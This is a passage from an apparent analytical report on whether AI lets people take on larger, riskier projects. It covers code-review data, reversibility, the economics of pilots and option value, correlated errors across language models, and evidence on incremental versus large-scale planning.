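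Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Every test had passed before the merge, so a million checks had failed to detect these errors. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. On 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) announced fixes for another 202 issues, but that release also added features and made many parts faster, so the number is not a count of porting errors.

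The port is a clear case of ambition expansion as defined here. The expected damage from translating Bun was zero while nobody would attempt it, just as Savery's steam pump burned no coal while it was too expensive to run. But the old version's crashes and leaks were also doing damage, and they would have continued. Total damage may well have fallen, even though AI led Sumner to take on a far larger project.

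We can't infer the error rate of such projects from one successful port, and people are less likely to write long accounts of the ones they abandon. The port also had advantages that most large plans lack, namely a fixed aim, to make the new program behave like the old one, and years of tests to check whether it did. However, the agents that looked for mistakes used the same model as the agents that made them, so they may have shared blind spots. The compiler and the old tests were more independent checks.

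### Riskier work

Anthropic's staff mostly reported being careful about what they delegated. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work to Claude. They preferred to give it tasks they could check easily or code they would soon throw away, and supervised it closely when the stakes were high. If they really work this way, much of the growth in output comes from tasks where an error would do little harm.

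However, their caution was already changing. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which he first used only on unfamiliar routes and now follows on his daily commute. People were also using Claude for work outside their expertise, where they are less likely to notice a mistake. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

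When people use AI to change code they don't own, their work may get less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in open-source projects. Contributors without ownership of the code, roughly meaning that other people had written and maintained it, submitted 67.5 percent of the pull requests written with AI. Projects approved these changes faster, and with less scrutiny, than changes from their core members. For pull requests written without AI, the pattern was reversed, and outsiders waited longer. The outsiders using AI may have been making simpler changes, so fast approval doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. But if the changes were similarly difficult, projects were giving less review to contributors who knew the code less well.

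The company that He and colleagues studied also relied less on human reviewers, which eased the limit they had placed on its output. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

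The available measures show no sudden drop in code quality. A slightly smaller share of pull requests were reverts, which remove an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Developers also did not need to fix their AI-assisted changes unusually often in the following two weeks.

Total faults can rise even when the share of faulty changes is flat or falling. At the April 2026 level of AI use, the study's models imply 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the chance that a given change would need reverting fell by about 20 percent. The growth in the number of changes added more than twice as many reverts as the lower rate would have prevented, which counts as backfire under the rebound condition.

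That is a mild form of the pattern this report is about. Reverting a change is usually an easy way to fix an error, and a company that makes 80 percent more improvements may gladly accept 40 percent more reverts. The count of reverts also leaves out errors that nobody notices, and people may notice fewer errors when they read less of the code. The fall in the share of reverts could also have causes other than AI, such as a shift towards safer kinds of change.

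Surveys of the wider industry have linked AI adoption to less stable software delivery. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals every year, estimated in its 2024 report that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often changes fail and need repair, and a 1.5 percent fall in the speed and frequency of delivery. DORA suspected that AI made it easy to write large changes, which are slower to deliver and fail more often. In its 2025 report, 90 percent of respondents used AI, and adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

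DORA's explanation implies that the effect of size on the error rate (*b* in the rebound condition) matters in practice, as METR's tests on longer tasks also suggested. But DORA's results are correlations between survey answers, and teams with unstable software may have had other reasons to adopt AI. He and colleagues followed the same people over time, which is a stronger design, but at only one company. Both sets of results could be right if that company had better automated tests than most.

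In *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023), Villa, Kosch and colleagues tested whether people take more risk because they feel a tool is helping them, which none of these other studies did. They told 30 people that a device would read their brain signals and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking, but it never played anything. Participants then played a card game in which each card they turned over could win or lose them points, so turning over more cards meant taking more risk.

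Those who expected the device to help them took more risks when they thought it was on, and many still believed afterwards that it had improved their performance. The device did nothing, so the extra risk can't have been a response to better abilities. This fits the earlier point that people respond to how safe they feel. But the experiment had few participants, who played for small stakes, and the device was not a chatbot or a programming agent. A manager deciding on a large project also has more time to think and colleagues who can object.

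### The missing measurement of stakes

At the company where output doubled, the number of lines each developer changed per month rose from 5,246 to 12,505, a factor of 2.4. If the error rate fell by about 20 percent, as the reverts suggest, and the loss from a faulty change is proportional to its length, expected damage per developer nearly doubled, since 2.4 times 0.8 is about 1.9. If all the extra code instead went into internal tools that could harm nobody, expected damage fell by about 20 percent. The study's data are compatible with both scenarios because they don't include how much harm a failure would have caused.

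The other studies also don't measure risk. Anthropic asked its staff how much of their work was new and how much they could delegate, but not what would happen if the work went wrong. Demirer and colleagues could judge the quality of software only from ratings and downloads. Lines of code, pull requests and releases are easy to count because programmers' tools record them automatically, whereas someone has to estimate a possible loss.

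When companies approve a project, they could estimate how much it could lose, how many people outside the company it could harm, how long it would take to undo, and how likely it is to fail. They would also need to ask whether anyone would have attempted it without AI. Records of rejected proposals also matter, because a company that starts approving plans it used to turn down has become more ambitious even if its staff propose the same things as before.

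With data on enough projects, researchers could estimate every number in the rebound condition. The count of projects gives *n*, and their budgets or numbers of users give *h*. Comparing large and small projects shows how the failure rate and the loss change with size, which gives *b* and *m*. Comparing projects of the same size before and after an improvement in AI gives *a*.

Researchers should record how much each project could lose before it starts, because large losses are too rare to wait for. A study would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Measuring a change in the average loss could take far more, since one disaster can outweigh thousands of small failures. Possible losses can be estimated for every project, including those that succeed. Past disasters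 suggest these estimates will often be too low, so researchers should compare them with later records of outages, refunds and insurance claims.

An experiment could test what causes any growth in the stakes. A large company could give some randomly chosen teams a cheaper AI of the same reliability, and others a more reliable one at the same price. If the teams with the cheaper AI proposed larger projects, cost had been limiting them. If the teams with the more reliable AI did, fear of failure had been holding them back, which would be evidence of risk compensation. Researchers could compare the proposals before anyone carried them out, so the experiment wouldn't require anyone to suffer a loss. It would be most useful in hospitals, banks and public utilities, where mistakes are often harder to undo than in software.

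## Reversibility and the value of testing first

*Reversibility* is how easily and completely people can undo a step once they notice an error in it. A programmer can usually undo a faulty change in minutes, but a hospital can't take back a wrong dose. Reversibility depends on the time, money and effort needed to undo the step, how much of the harm that removes, and how likely someone is to notice the error while the step can still be undone.

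Suppose a company has AI move its customer records to a new system, and a botched move would cost it 200 (in thousands of dollars). Going back to the old system costs 20 and removes 80 percent of the harm, so staff who notice the error in time reduce the loss by 160 − 20 = 140. If they have a 90 percent chance of noticing in time, a botched move costs 74 on average instead of 200. In general, if *L* is the loss, *r* the share that people can undo, *u* the cost of undoing it and *w* the chance of noticing in time, the remaining loss is

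*L* − *w*(*rL* − *u*)

as long as undoing removes more harm than it costs. If the chance of noticing falls to 50 percent, the loss rises from 74 to 130, although the backups are as good as before. A company can therefore lose much of the benefit of its backups just by having its staff read less of what the AI does.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at about a million actions that AI agents took for its customers and found that only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. The figure also applies to single actions, while a plan may contain hundreds. If irreversible actions were spread at random, about 55 percent of plans with 100 actions would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true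 share is likely to be lower. A series of reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. For example, a company that dismisses its bookkeepers one at a time can replace any one of them, but it may not be able to rebuild the whole accounts department.

People also change how they watch for errors as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Monitoring is reasonable when the agent is editing a draft, but if the agent has already sent a payment, it is too late to interrupt.

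### The value of keeping a choice open

Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a reason to delay irreversible decisions. If people expect to learn more about the consequences later, they have a reason to wait, even if waiting has drawbacks.

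The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. The numbers here are illustrative. Farming would earn 90 in each of two periods, or 180 in total. The forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is worth either 250 or 30, with equal probability, depending on what biologists find there. Keeping the forest for good is therefore worth 20 + 140 = 160 on average, so clearing it now looks better.

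But the country can also keep the forest for one period and then decide. If the forest turns out to be worth 250, the country keeps it. Otherwise, it clears the forest and earns 90. On average, this is worth 20 + 170 = 190, which beats clearing the forest now. If the second-period value were either 150 or 130 instead, the average would still be 140, but the country would keep the forest whatever the biologists found. Waiting would then be worth only 160, so the country should clear the forest now. Keeping a choice open is therefore worth more the less one knows, but only if one can learn more before deciding.

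Economists measure this advantage in two ways, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes in *What's the Option?*. The *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the amount that the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting. Here it is 30, because learning raises that value from 160 to 190. The country should clear the forest now only if clearing is worth over 30 more than keeping it for good, and it is worth only 20 more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who popularised the idea for business investments in 1994, measured how much the chance to wait improves on the best now-or-never choice. Here the improvement is 10, from 180 to 190. They argued that a company which invests irreversibly should count the option it gives up as part of the investment's cost.

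A principal usually chooses how large to make a plan as well as whether to go ahead. Several economists argued that the 1974 result often fails when size is a choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) disagreed in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* and considered the real exceptions unusual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, for people who are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. Otherwise, someone who expects to learn more should usually begin with a smaller commitment.

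There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained the size and timing of investments by Canadian copper mines. A study of Costa Rican forests, cited in the OECD chapter, found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than conventional questions about the forests' worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, people implicitly wanted compensation for deciding now instead of a year later, equal to more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup.

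### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

The country in the forest example learns while it waits, but people may learn about a new technology only by using it. Economists disagree about what that implies for AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn over time whether a technology is harmful, regardless of how much they use it. If it proves harmful, some industries that adopted it can't switch back to what they used before. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually and speed up only when disaster has become unlikely. It can be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because the possible damage grows with its capability. A short delay also gives up little compared with the large gains still to come.

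Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only in use. In his model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the scale of its adoption, so half-scale adoption gives a 50 percent chance. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period at full scale, but has a 25 percent chance of also doing damage of 4 per period. There are two periods, weighted equally for simplicity.

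In the first period of Gans's model, the AI's expected benefit and damage cancel out. Full adoption is still worthwhile if people can drop the AI afterwards, because they find out for certain whether it is harmful and have a 75 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second period. If they can't drop it, full adoption is worth nothing on average, and their best option is to start at half scale and expand if no harm appears, which is worth about 0.19. The model therefore supports trying things early when people can reverse the decision, and starting small when they can't.

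Dropping the AI in this model stops further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, trying the AI at full scale would be a very bad idea, even if people could easily stop. The word "reversible" can hide this difference, so it helps to separate the share of harm that people can undo from how hard it is to undo the step.

Engineers can find some errors, such as crashes, in a laboratory, but they can't learn there how chatbots affect what teenagers learn over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman use language models in secondary schools as an example of something that may be impossible to roll back even if it proves harmful. In that case, a trial in some schools makes more sense than waiting for a laboratory result or putting the models in every school at once.

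### When a pilot pays

A *pilot* is a small trial run meant to reveal an error before it causes a large loss. In an example invented for this reference, a plan loses 200 if it goes wrong, and a pilot costs 5 and always reveals the error in time to avoid the loss. The pilot is worth running when the error rate times 200 exceeds 5, which means an error rate above 2.5 percent.

At an error rate of 10 percent, the pilot prevents an average loss of 20, which is more than it costs, so the principal runs it and expected damage is zero. If better AI cuts the error rate to 2 percent, the pilot would prevent an average loss of only 4, which is less than it costs, so the principal skips it. Expected damage then rises from 0 to 4 because no pilot stops the remaining errors, even though nobody has attempted more plans or larger ones.

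The principal is right to skip the pilot, since it used to spend 5 on each one and now expects to lose 4. A principal that knows the error rate and bears the whole loss skips the pilot only when the expected loss is smaller than the pilot's cost, so skipping it can't add more than 5 to expected damage. The increase can be much larger if the principal bears only part of the loss or misjudges the error rate. For example, if it believes the rate is 2 percent when it is 10, it skips the pilot and expected damage is 20.

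AI can also make pilots cheaper, for instance by building a prototype or writing thousands of test cases. If the cost falls to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5 percent, so at an error rate of 2 percent the principal goes back to running the pilot, and expected damage returns to zero.

Larger stakes have a similar effect. If the plan could lose 2,000 and the pilot still costs 5, the pilot is worth running at any error rate above 0.25 percent. Taking on larger projects can therefore lead people to test more. But a pilot for a larger plan may also cost more. If it cost 50, the threshold would go back up to 2.5 percent.

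Greater competence thus removes one reason to test but also lowers the cost of testing, so the outcome depends on whether the expected loss or the cost of the pilot falls faster. At the start, the expected loss was 20 and the pilot cost 5. Suppose each new generation of AI halves the error rate but cuts the cost of a pilot by only a quarter. The principal keeps testing for three generations and stops at the fourth, when the expected loss is 1.25 and the pilot costs 1.58. If the pilot's cost also halved with each generation, the principal would keep testing indefinitely.

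The cost of a pilot probably falls fastest when a computer can run the whole test. AI can check a payroll program against ten years of payslips overnight. It can't make patients recover faster in a drug trial, and a shop that wants to know whether customers will come back has to wait. In those cases, the error rate could easily fall faster than the cost of testing.

Pilots and backups can also replace each other. In the customer records example, good backups reduced the loss from 200 to 74, which raises the error rate above which a pilot costing 5 is worth running from 2.5 to about 6.8 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, a company without backups would therefore run the pilot and have no expected damage. With backups, it would skip the pilot and have an expected damage of 3.7, but it would still be better off because it would save the 5 that the pilot costs.

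### Pilots that miss errors

Few pilots reveal every error. If a pilot catches only 60 percent of errors, it prevents 60 percent of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 4.2 percent. The table compares this pilot with a perfect one.

| Error rate | Stakes | Cost of pilot | Expected damage, perfect pilot | Expected damage, pilot that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
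| 2% | 200 | 5 | 4 (no pilot) | 4 (no pilot) |
| 2% | 200 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 5 | 0 | 16 |

With the weaker pilot, better AI cuts expected damage from 8 to 4 even though the principal stops testing. The pilot let 40 percent of errors through, and the better AI makes only 20 percent as many errors as the old one. When the error rate falls fivefold, giving up the pilot raises expected damage only if the pilot caught more than 80 percent of errors, and the increase is larger the more errors the pilot caught.

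The last row gives the opposite result. With a perfect pilot, larger stakes do no harm, because the principal always finds the error first. With the weaker pilot, a tenfold increase in stakes raises expected damage to 16, twice the original level. If the principal runs the same pilot before and after the improvement, the earlier break-even rule still applies.

The share of errors that a pilot catches may also change as AI improves. In the earlier example, AI cut execution error from 8.5 to 0.5 points and left 1.5 points of mistaken aims. Suppose a pilot reveals every execution error but no mistaken aims, as a trial of new accounting software might show whether it works but not whether the company needs it. Before the improvement, the pilot catches 85 percent of errors and prevents an average loss of 17. Afterward, it catches only 25 percent and prevents an average loss of 1, so a principal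 who has to pay 5 for it will skip it. Expected damage then rises from 3 to 4, and even a free pilot would only bring it back to 3. To reduce it further, the principal would need to test the aim itself, for example by asking the people the plan is meant to help.

A small trial can miss errors that appear only at full size, like the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. A larger trial is more likely to reveal them, but it does more harm if it fails. In Gans's model, this trade-off leads people to start at half scale when they can't reverse the decision.

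### Repeated chances of ruin

The calculations so far compare averages, which can mislead a principal who can't recover from a loss, because one failure also prevents everything the principal would have done later.

Suppose a company stakes all its wealth on one plan after another. Each plan has a 99 percent chance of raising that wealth by 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of wiping it out. The average gain is nearly 4 percent per plan, so after 100 plans the company has, on average, about 48 times what it started with. But its chance of surviving all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, and in the other 63 percent of cases it has nothing. The high average comes entirely from the cases in which it survives, where it ends up with about 131 times its original wealth.

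An investor with shares in a thousand such companies could expect roughly the average result, provided the companies failed independently. But each company goes through only one sequence of plans and will probably be ruined. If it stakes half its wealth on each plan, its average result falls to about 7 times the starting amount, but no single failure can wipe it out, and its median result rises from zero to almost 6 times the starting amount.

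If AI cuts a company's chance of ruin to 0.2 percent per plan, its chance of ruin over 100 plans falls from 63 to about 18 percent. But if the company also uses the AI to attempt 500 plans in the same period, the chance rises back to 63 percent. A pilot would help only if it revealed the errors that could ruin the company.

These figures assume that each plan carries its own independent risk. If the danger is a hidden flaw in the AI that would ruin the company on the first plan or not at all, 100 plans carry the same 1 percent risk as one. In that case, each success is evidence that the flaw isn't there. A company can't always tell which situation it is in, because a long run of successes may mean either that its AI is sound or that the conditions that would make it fail haven't come up yet.

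### Many small plans or one large plan

People can often avoid ruin by dividing what they have among many plans. At an error rate of 2 percent, one plan that puts 1,000 at stake has the same expected loss as 1,000 plans that each put 1 at stake, which is 20. But the large plan has a 2 percent chance of losing all 1,000. If the small plans fail independently, their total loss will be between about 11 and 29 in 95 percent of cases, and the chance of losing 50 or more is less than one in ten million.

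Now suppose all the small plans rely on the same AI model, and 0.5 percentage points of each plan's 2 percent chance of failure come from a blind spot that would make every plan fail at once. The expected damage is still 20, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 50 for the single large plan. Splitting the plan makes total loss only a quarter as likely, whereas with independent errors it would make total loss practically impossible.

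Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

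*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right more than 99 percent of the time. At least one of the models knew the answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but someone polling them would not have known which one to believe.

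A model's confidence may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All of them got six questions wrong, and when they chose the same wrong answer, they tended to choose it consistently. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

These figures don't measure the chance that two plans fail together. If two models give different wrong answers to the same question, both have failed, but the 60 percent figure counts that as disagreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. But that measure is still based on exam questions, and real plans differ in their aims, data and staff,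 which should make their failures less alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers using AI to rank applicants for the same kind of job, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If all 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But if the models underrated someone for the same bad reason, applying to more employers would not have helped much.

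Shared errors also make pilots less effective when AI checks the results. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A principal who has one model carry out a pilot and another judge it may therefore miss many of the most important errors. It is safer to use checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as comparing a new payroll system's output with what staff were paid.

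As AI improves, shared errors could make up a growing part of the remaining risk. Suppose the error rate of the thousand small plans falls from 2 to 1 percent because the AI makes fewer independent mistakes, but the blind spot remains. Expected damage falls from 20 to 10, but the chance of losing everything is still 1 in 200. Someone tracking only average failure rates would see the improvement but not that the largest possible loss was as likely as before.

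One advantage of shared errors is that finding the blind spot once protects everyone. In the example, the blind spot accounts for an expected damage of 5 across all the plans, so a pilot that reveals it is worth up to 5 to the principals together. It is worth at most 0.005 to each of them, so none has much reason to run one alone. An early failure can also reveal the blind spot, without a pilot, if the principals start at different times and the first one to fail warns the rest.

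## Whether cheap capability leads to smaller steps

AI makes it easier to start many small projects as well as a few large ones. If people responded by breaking their plans into smaller steps, better AI could lower both the stakes and the error rate. Philosophers and political scientists recommended working in small steps long before AI existed, mainly because nobody can foresee all the effects of a large plan.

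### The case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he began in response to the rise of fascism and the Second World War, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He opposed rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small reforms that people keep correcting as they see the results. *Piecemeal social engineering* explains that he took this view because new knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict what people will learn. He also thought that a government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. *The society most conducive* quotes his remark that someone who opens a shop "is carrying out a kind of social experiment on a small scale".

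The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) made a more practical argument in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*. He imagined an official setting policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against that list. Lindblom thought this works only for very simple problems. In practice, he argued, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and they work out what they value as they choose rather than beforehand (University of Utah, *"Muddling Through"?*). Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well.

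James C. Scott reached similar conclusions in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), after studying government schemes that went badly wrong, such as collective farms in the Soviet Union. Working Library's *Take small steps* reproduces his four rules: take small steps, favour reversibility, plan on surprises, and plan on the inventiveness of the people who join later. To illustrate the first, Scott used the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's image of a mouse that falls down a deep mineshaft and walks away, while a horse splashes. The number *m* in the rebound condition describes the same effect. If losses grow faster than size, one large plan puts more at stake than several small ones of the same total size. Scott wrote that he was not making a blanket case against planning (SchansBlog, 2018).

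Better AI weakens Lindblom's argument more than Popper's. Lindblom's official can't compare every policy because nobody has the time or brainpower. A computer that can compare thousands of policies eases that limit, so an official who has one might feel ready for a much bigger reform. But faster analysis doesn't make it possible to predict what people will discover next year or how they will react to the reform.

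### Smaller first investments

The best evidence that a cheaper technology can lead people to make smaller commitments comes from venture capital. In early 2006, Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. Before that, the founders of a web company had to buy enough servers for all the users they hoped to attract. Afterward, they could rent a little computing power and add more if customers came. Renting cost more per unit, so it mainly saved money on the first test of an idea.

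*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studied how American investors responded. It divided 26 types of business into eight that benefited from the new service (such as software and consumer information services) and 18 that gained little (such as drug development and semiconductors). It used data on the first investments in 8,961 startups to compare how investment in the two groups changed between 2002–2005 and 2006–2010.

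| Outcome | Change in the businesses that benefited, relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| Size of first investment | 15 to 27% smaller |
| Chance that an investor joined the board | 14 to 21% lower |
| Rise in a startup's value before its second investment, if it got one | 15 to 20% larger |
| Total money raised after three years, among survivors | No difference |

Startups that benefited were also more likely to fail, and their founders were younger and less experienced than before. Investors called the new approach "spray and pray". They put a little money into many startups, supervised them less and abandoned more of them. The results didn't change when Ewens and colleagues left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, or companies that made phone apps. When they pretended that the service had started a year earlier or later, the effects largely disappeared. (Two of the three researchers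 advise and invest in a venture fund that supplied some of the data.)

First investments became smaller, but investors made many more of them. The number of startups receiving a first investment rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the businesses that benefited, and from about 350 to 450 in the rest. Relative to the rest, the number grew by about 45 percent. If each investment was 15 to 27 percent smaller, total first investment still grew by roughly 6 to 23 percent, which is a rebound of more than 100 percent. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different parts of the study. It also measures investors' money, not the harm a startup could do to others.

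The types of business that investors could test quickly took a growing share of new investments. Types that took longer to test, such as cancer drugs, received a smaller share, though no fewer investments than before. If AI has a similar effect, people will expand most in fields where they can see early results cheaply.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

Internet companies often run A/B tests, in which they show a change to some randomly chosen users and compare them with the others. A company with a limited number of users can test a few ideas on many people each, or many ideas on a few people each. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) worked out that the better choice depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes.

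Suppose the results for individual users have a standard deviation of 10 points. A test on 10,000 users then measures the average effect of an idea with a standard error of 0.1 points, and a test on 100 users with a standard error of 1 point. The small test will probably miss an idea that adds 0.3 points, but it will easily detect one that adds 10. If all of a company's ideas are worth a fraction of a point, the company will learn almost nothing from small tests and should run one large test. If it occasionally has a ten-point idea, the company should run 100 small tests instead, because it can try 100 ideas and still detect the ten-point one.

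In the model, the best strategy depends on whether the *third moment* of the ideas' values (roughly, the average of their cubes) is finite. If ideas with twice the gain are more than eight times rarer, it is finite and a few large tests are best. If they are less than eight times rarer, exceptional ideas dominate and many small tests are best. The 2018 draft of *A/B Testing* analysed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its estimates imply that, among Bing's best ideas, those with twice the gain were only two to four times rarer. The draft concluded that Bing's tests, which typically involved about 20 million users, were larger than necessary, and that Bing would profit from testing more ideas on fewer people each.

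AI that suggests ten times as many ideas would push a company like Bing towards even smaller tests, since it wouldn't have ten times as many users. But the model doesn't account for what happens to people during the test, which is reasonable for a search page that a user may see for a week, but not for a new drug. The effects of different changes also just add up in the model, so it leaves out changes that are harmless on their own but harmful together.

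### Building in repeated parts

In 2002, the British government began a programme to computerise the National Health Service in England. By 2011 its budget had grown from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion, and the government decided to dismantle it. In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) estimate its benefits at no more than a quarter of its cost. They contrast the programme with Apple's iPod, which began as a music player and developed step by step into the iPhone.

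According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 percent of the large projects in Bent Flyvbjerg's data exceeded their budget, their schedule or both. Among IT projects, 18 percent went over budget by at least 50 percent, and their average overrun was 447 percent. Those projects add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for all IT projects, so a manager who plans for a typical overrun will be unprepared for the worst ones. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester also examined 2,062 public projects in 104 countries and found that, on average, every type cost more than planned and delivered less, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021).

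Nuclear power plants run over budget by an average of 120 percent, according to a passage from Flyvbjerg's book in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Wind and solar farms tend to keep to their budgets, which he attributes to modularity, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders can correct a mistake on the first few before they install the rest.

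Separate research supports the ranking. More than 60 percent of energy projects worldwide ran over budget in a 2025 study, while solar farms and transmission lines often came in early or below cost, according to the University of Chicago's *A new study from the Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability* (2025). The study covered projects from dams to hydrogen plants, including power plants as small as 1 megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk solar shows lowest say US researchers* (2025). Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes an earlier comparison in which hydroelectric dams, which averaged 1,865 megawatts, had larger overruns than wind and solar farms, which averaged under 40. However, a dam differs from a solar farm in much more than size, so the comparison can't show whether a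 small dam would keep to its budget.

Flyvbjerg's data also have critics. *Debunking 'fake news' in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked a well-known 2002 study of transport projects by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues. According to TransportXtra's *In depth academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the study's sample unrepresentative and its starting point for measuring overruns ambiguous, and saw no evidence for its claim that planners underestimate costs through delusion or deception. But they agreed that overruns are common. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and eleven co-authors, 2018) replied that good research uses a consistent starting point and doesn't discard extreme cases.

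The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost 100 million when they decide to build it, the builder's contract is for 140 million, and the final bill is 150 million. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build, which gives an overrun of 50 percent. Many of his critics prefer to measure from the contract price, which gives 7 percent.

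Ansar and Flyvbjerg's own comparison of NASA with the rocket company SpaceX has this problem. They describe NASA's missions as mostly one-off designs, whereas SpaceX built a small rocket and kept improving it. Costs exceeded the plan by an average of 90 percent across 118 NASA missions and 1.1 percent across 16 SpaceX missions. NASA took about 82 months from decision to launch and SpaceX about 49. NASA ran 57 percent late and SpaceX 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

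But Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's overruns from the decision to build and SpaceX's from the contract price, and they acknowledge that this favours SpaceX. Where a contract had a fixed price, SpaceX would have absorbed any extra costs, so they wouldn't show up in the customer's bill. The cost of developing the Falcon 9 rocket is better evidence. SpaceX spent about $390 million, and NASA estimated that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

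Even this doesn't prove that small steps made the difference, because two organisations can differ in many ways. The Space Review points out that other companies with fixed-price NASA contracts haven't matched SpaceX, citing the repeated failures of Boeing's Starliner capsule. The type of contract therefore can't be the whole explanation, but SpaceX may have succeeded because it had better engineers, not because it took smaller steps.

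### Undo, sandboxes and simulated people

Developers have begun to build small, reversible steps into AI agents. In 2025, Yinfang Chen and colleagues introduced STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services. After each attempted repair, STRATUS checks whether the service is worse than before, and if so, it undoes the repair and tries something else. On two standard sets of faults, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents.

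The ability to undo changes can also encourage people to attempt more. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which save a program before each change so the user can return to an earlier version. Anthropic recommended them for more ambitious tasks. The checkpoints covered Claude's edits to files but not the effects of commands it ran, such as a deleted database, so a user who relied on them for a larger job might have been less protected than they felt.

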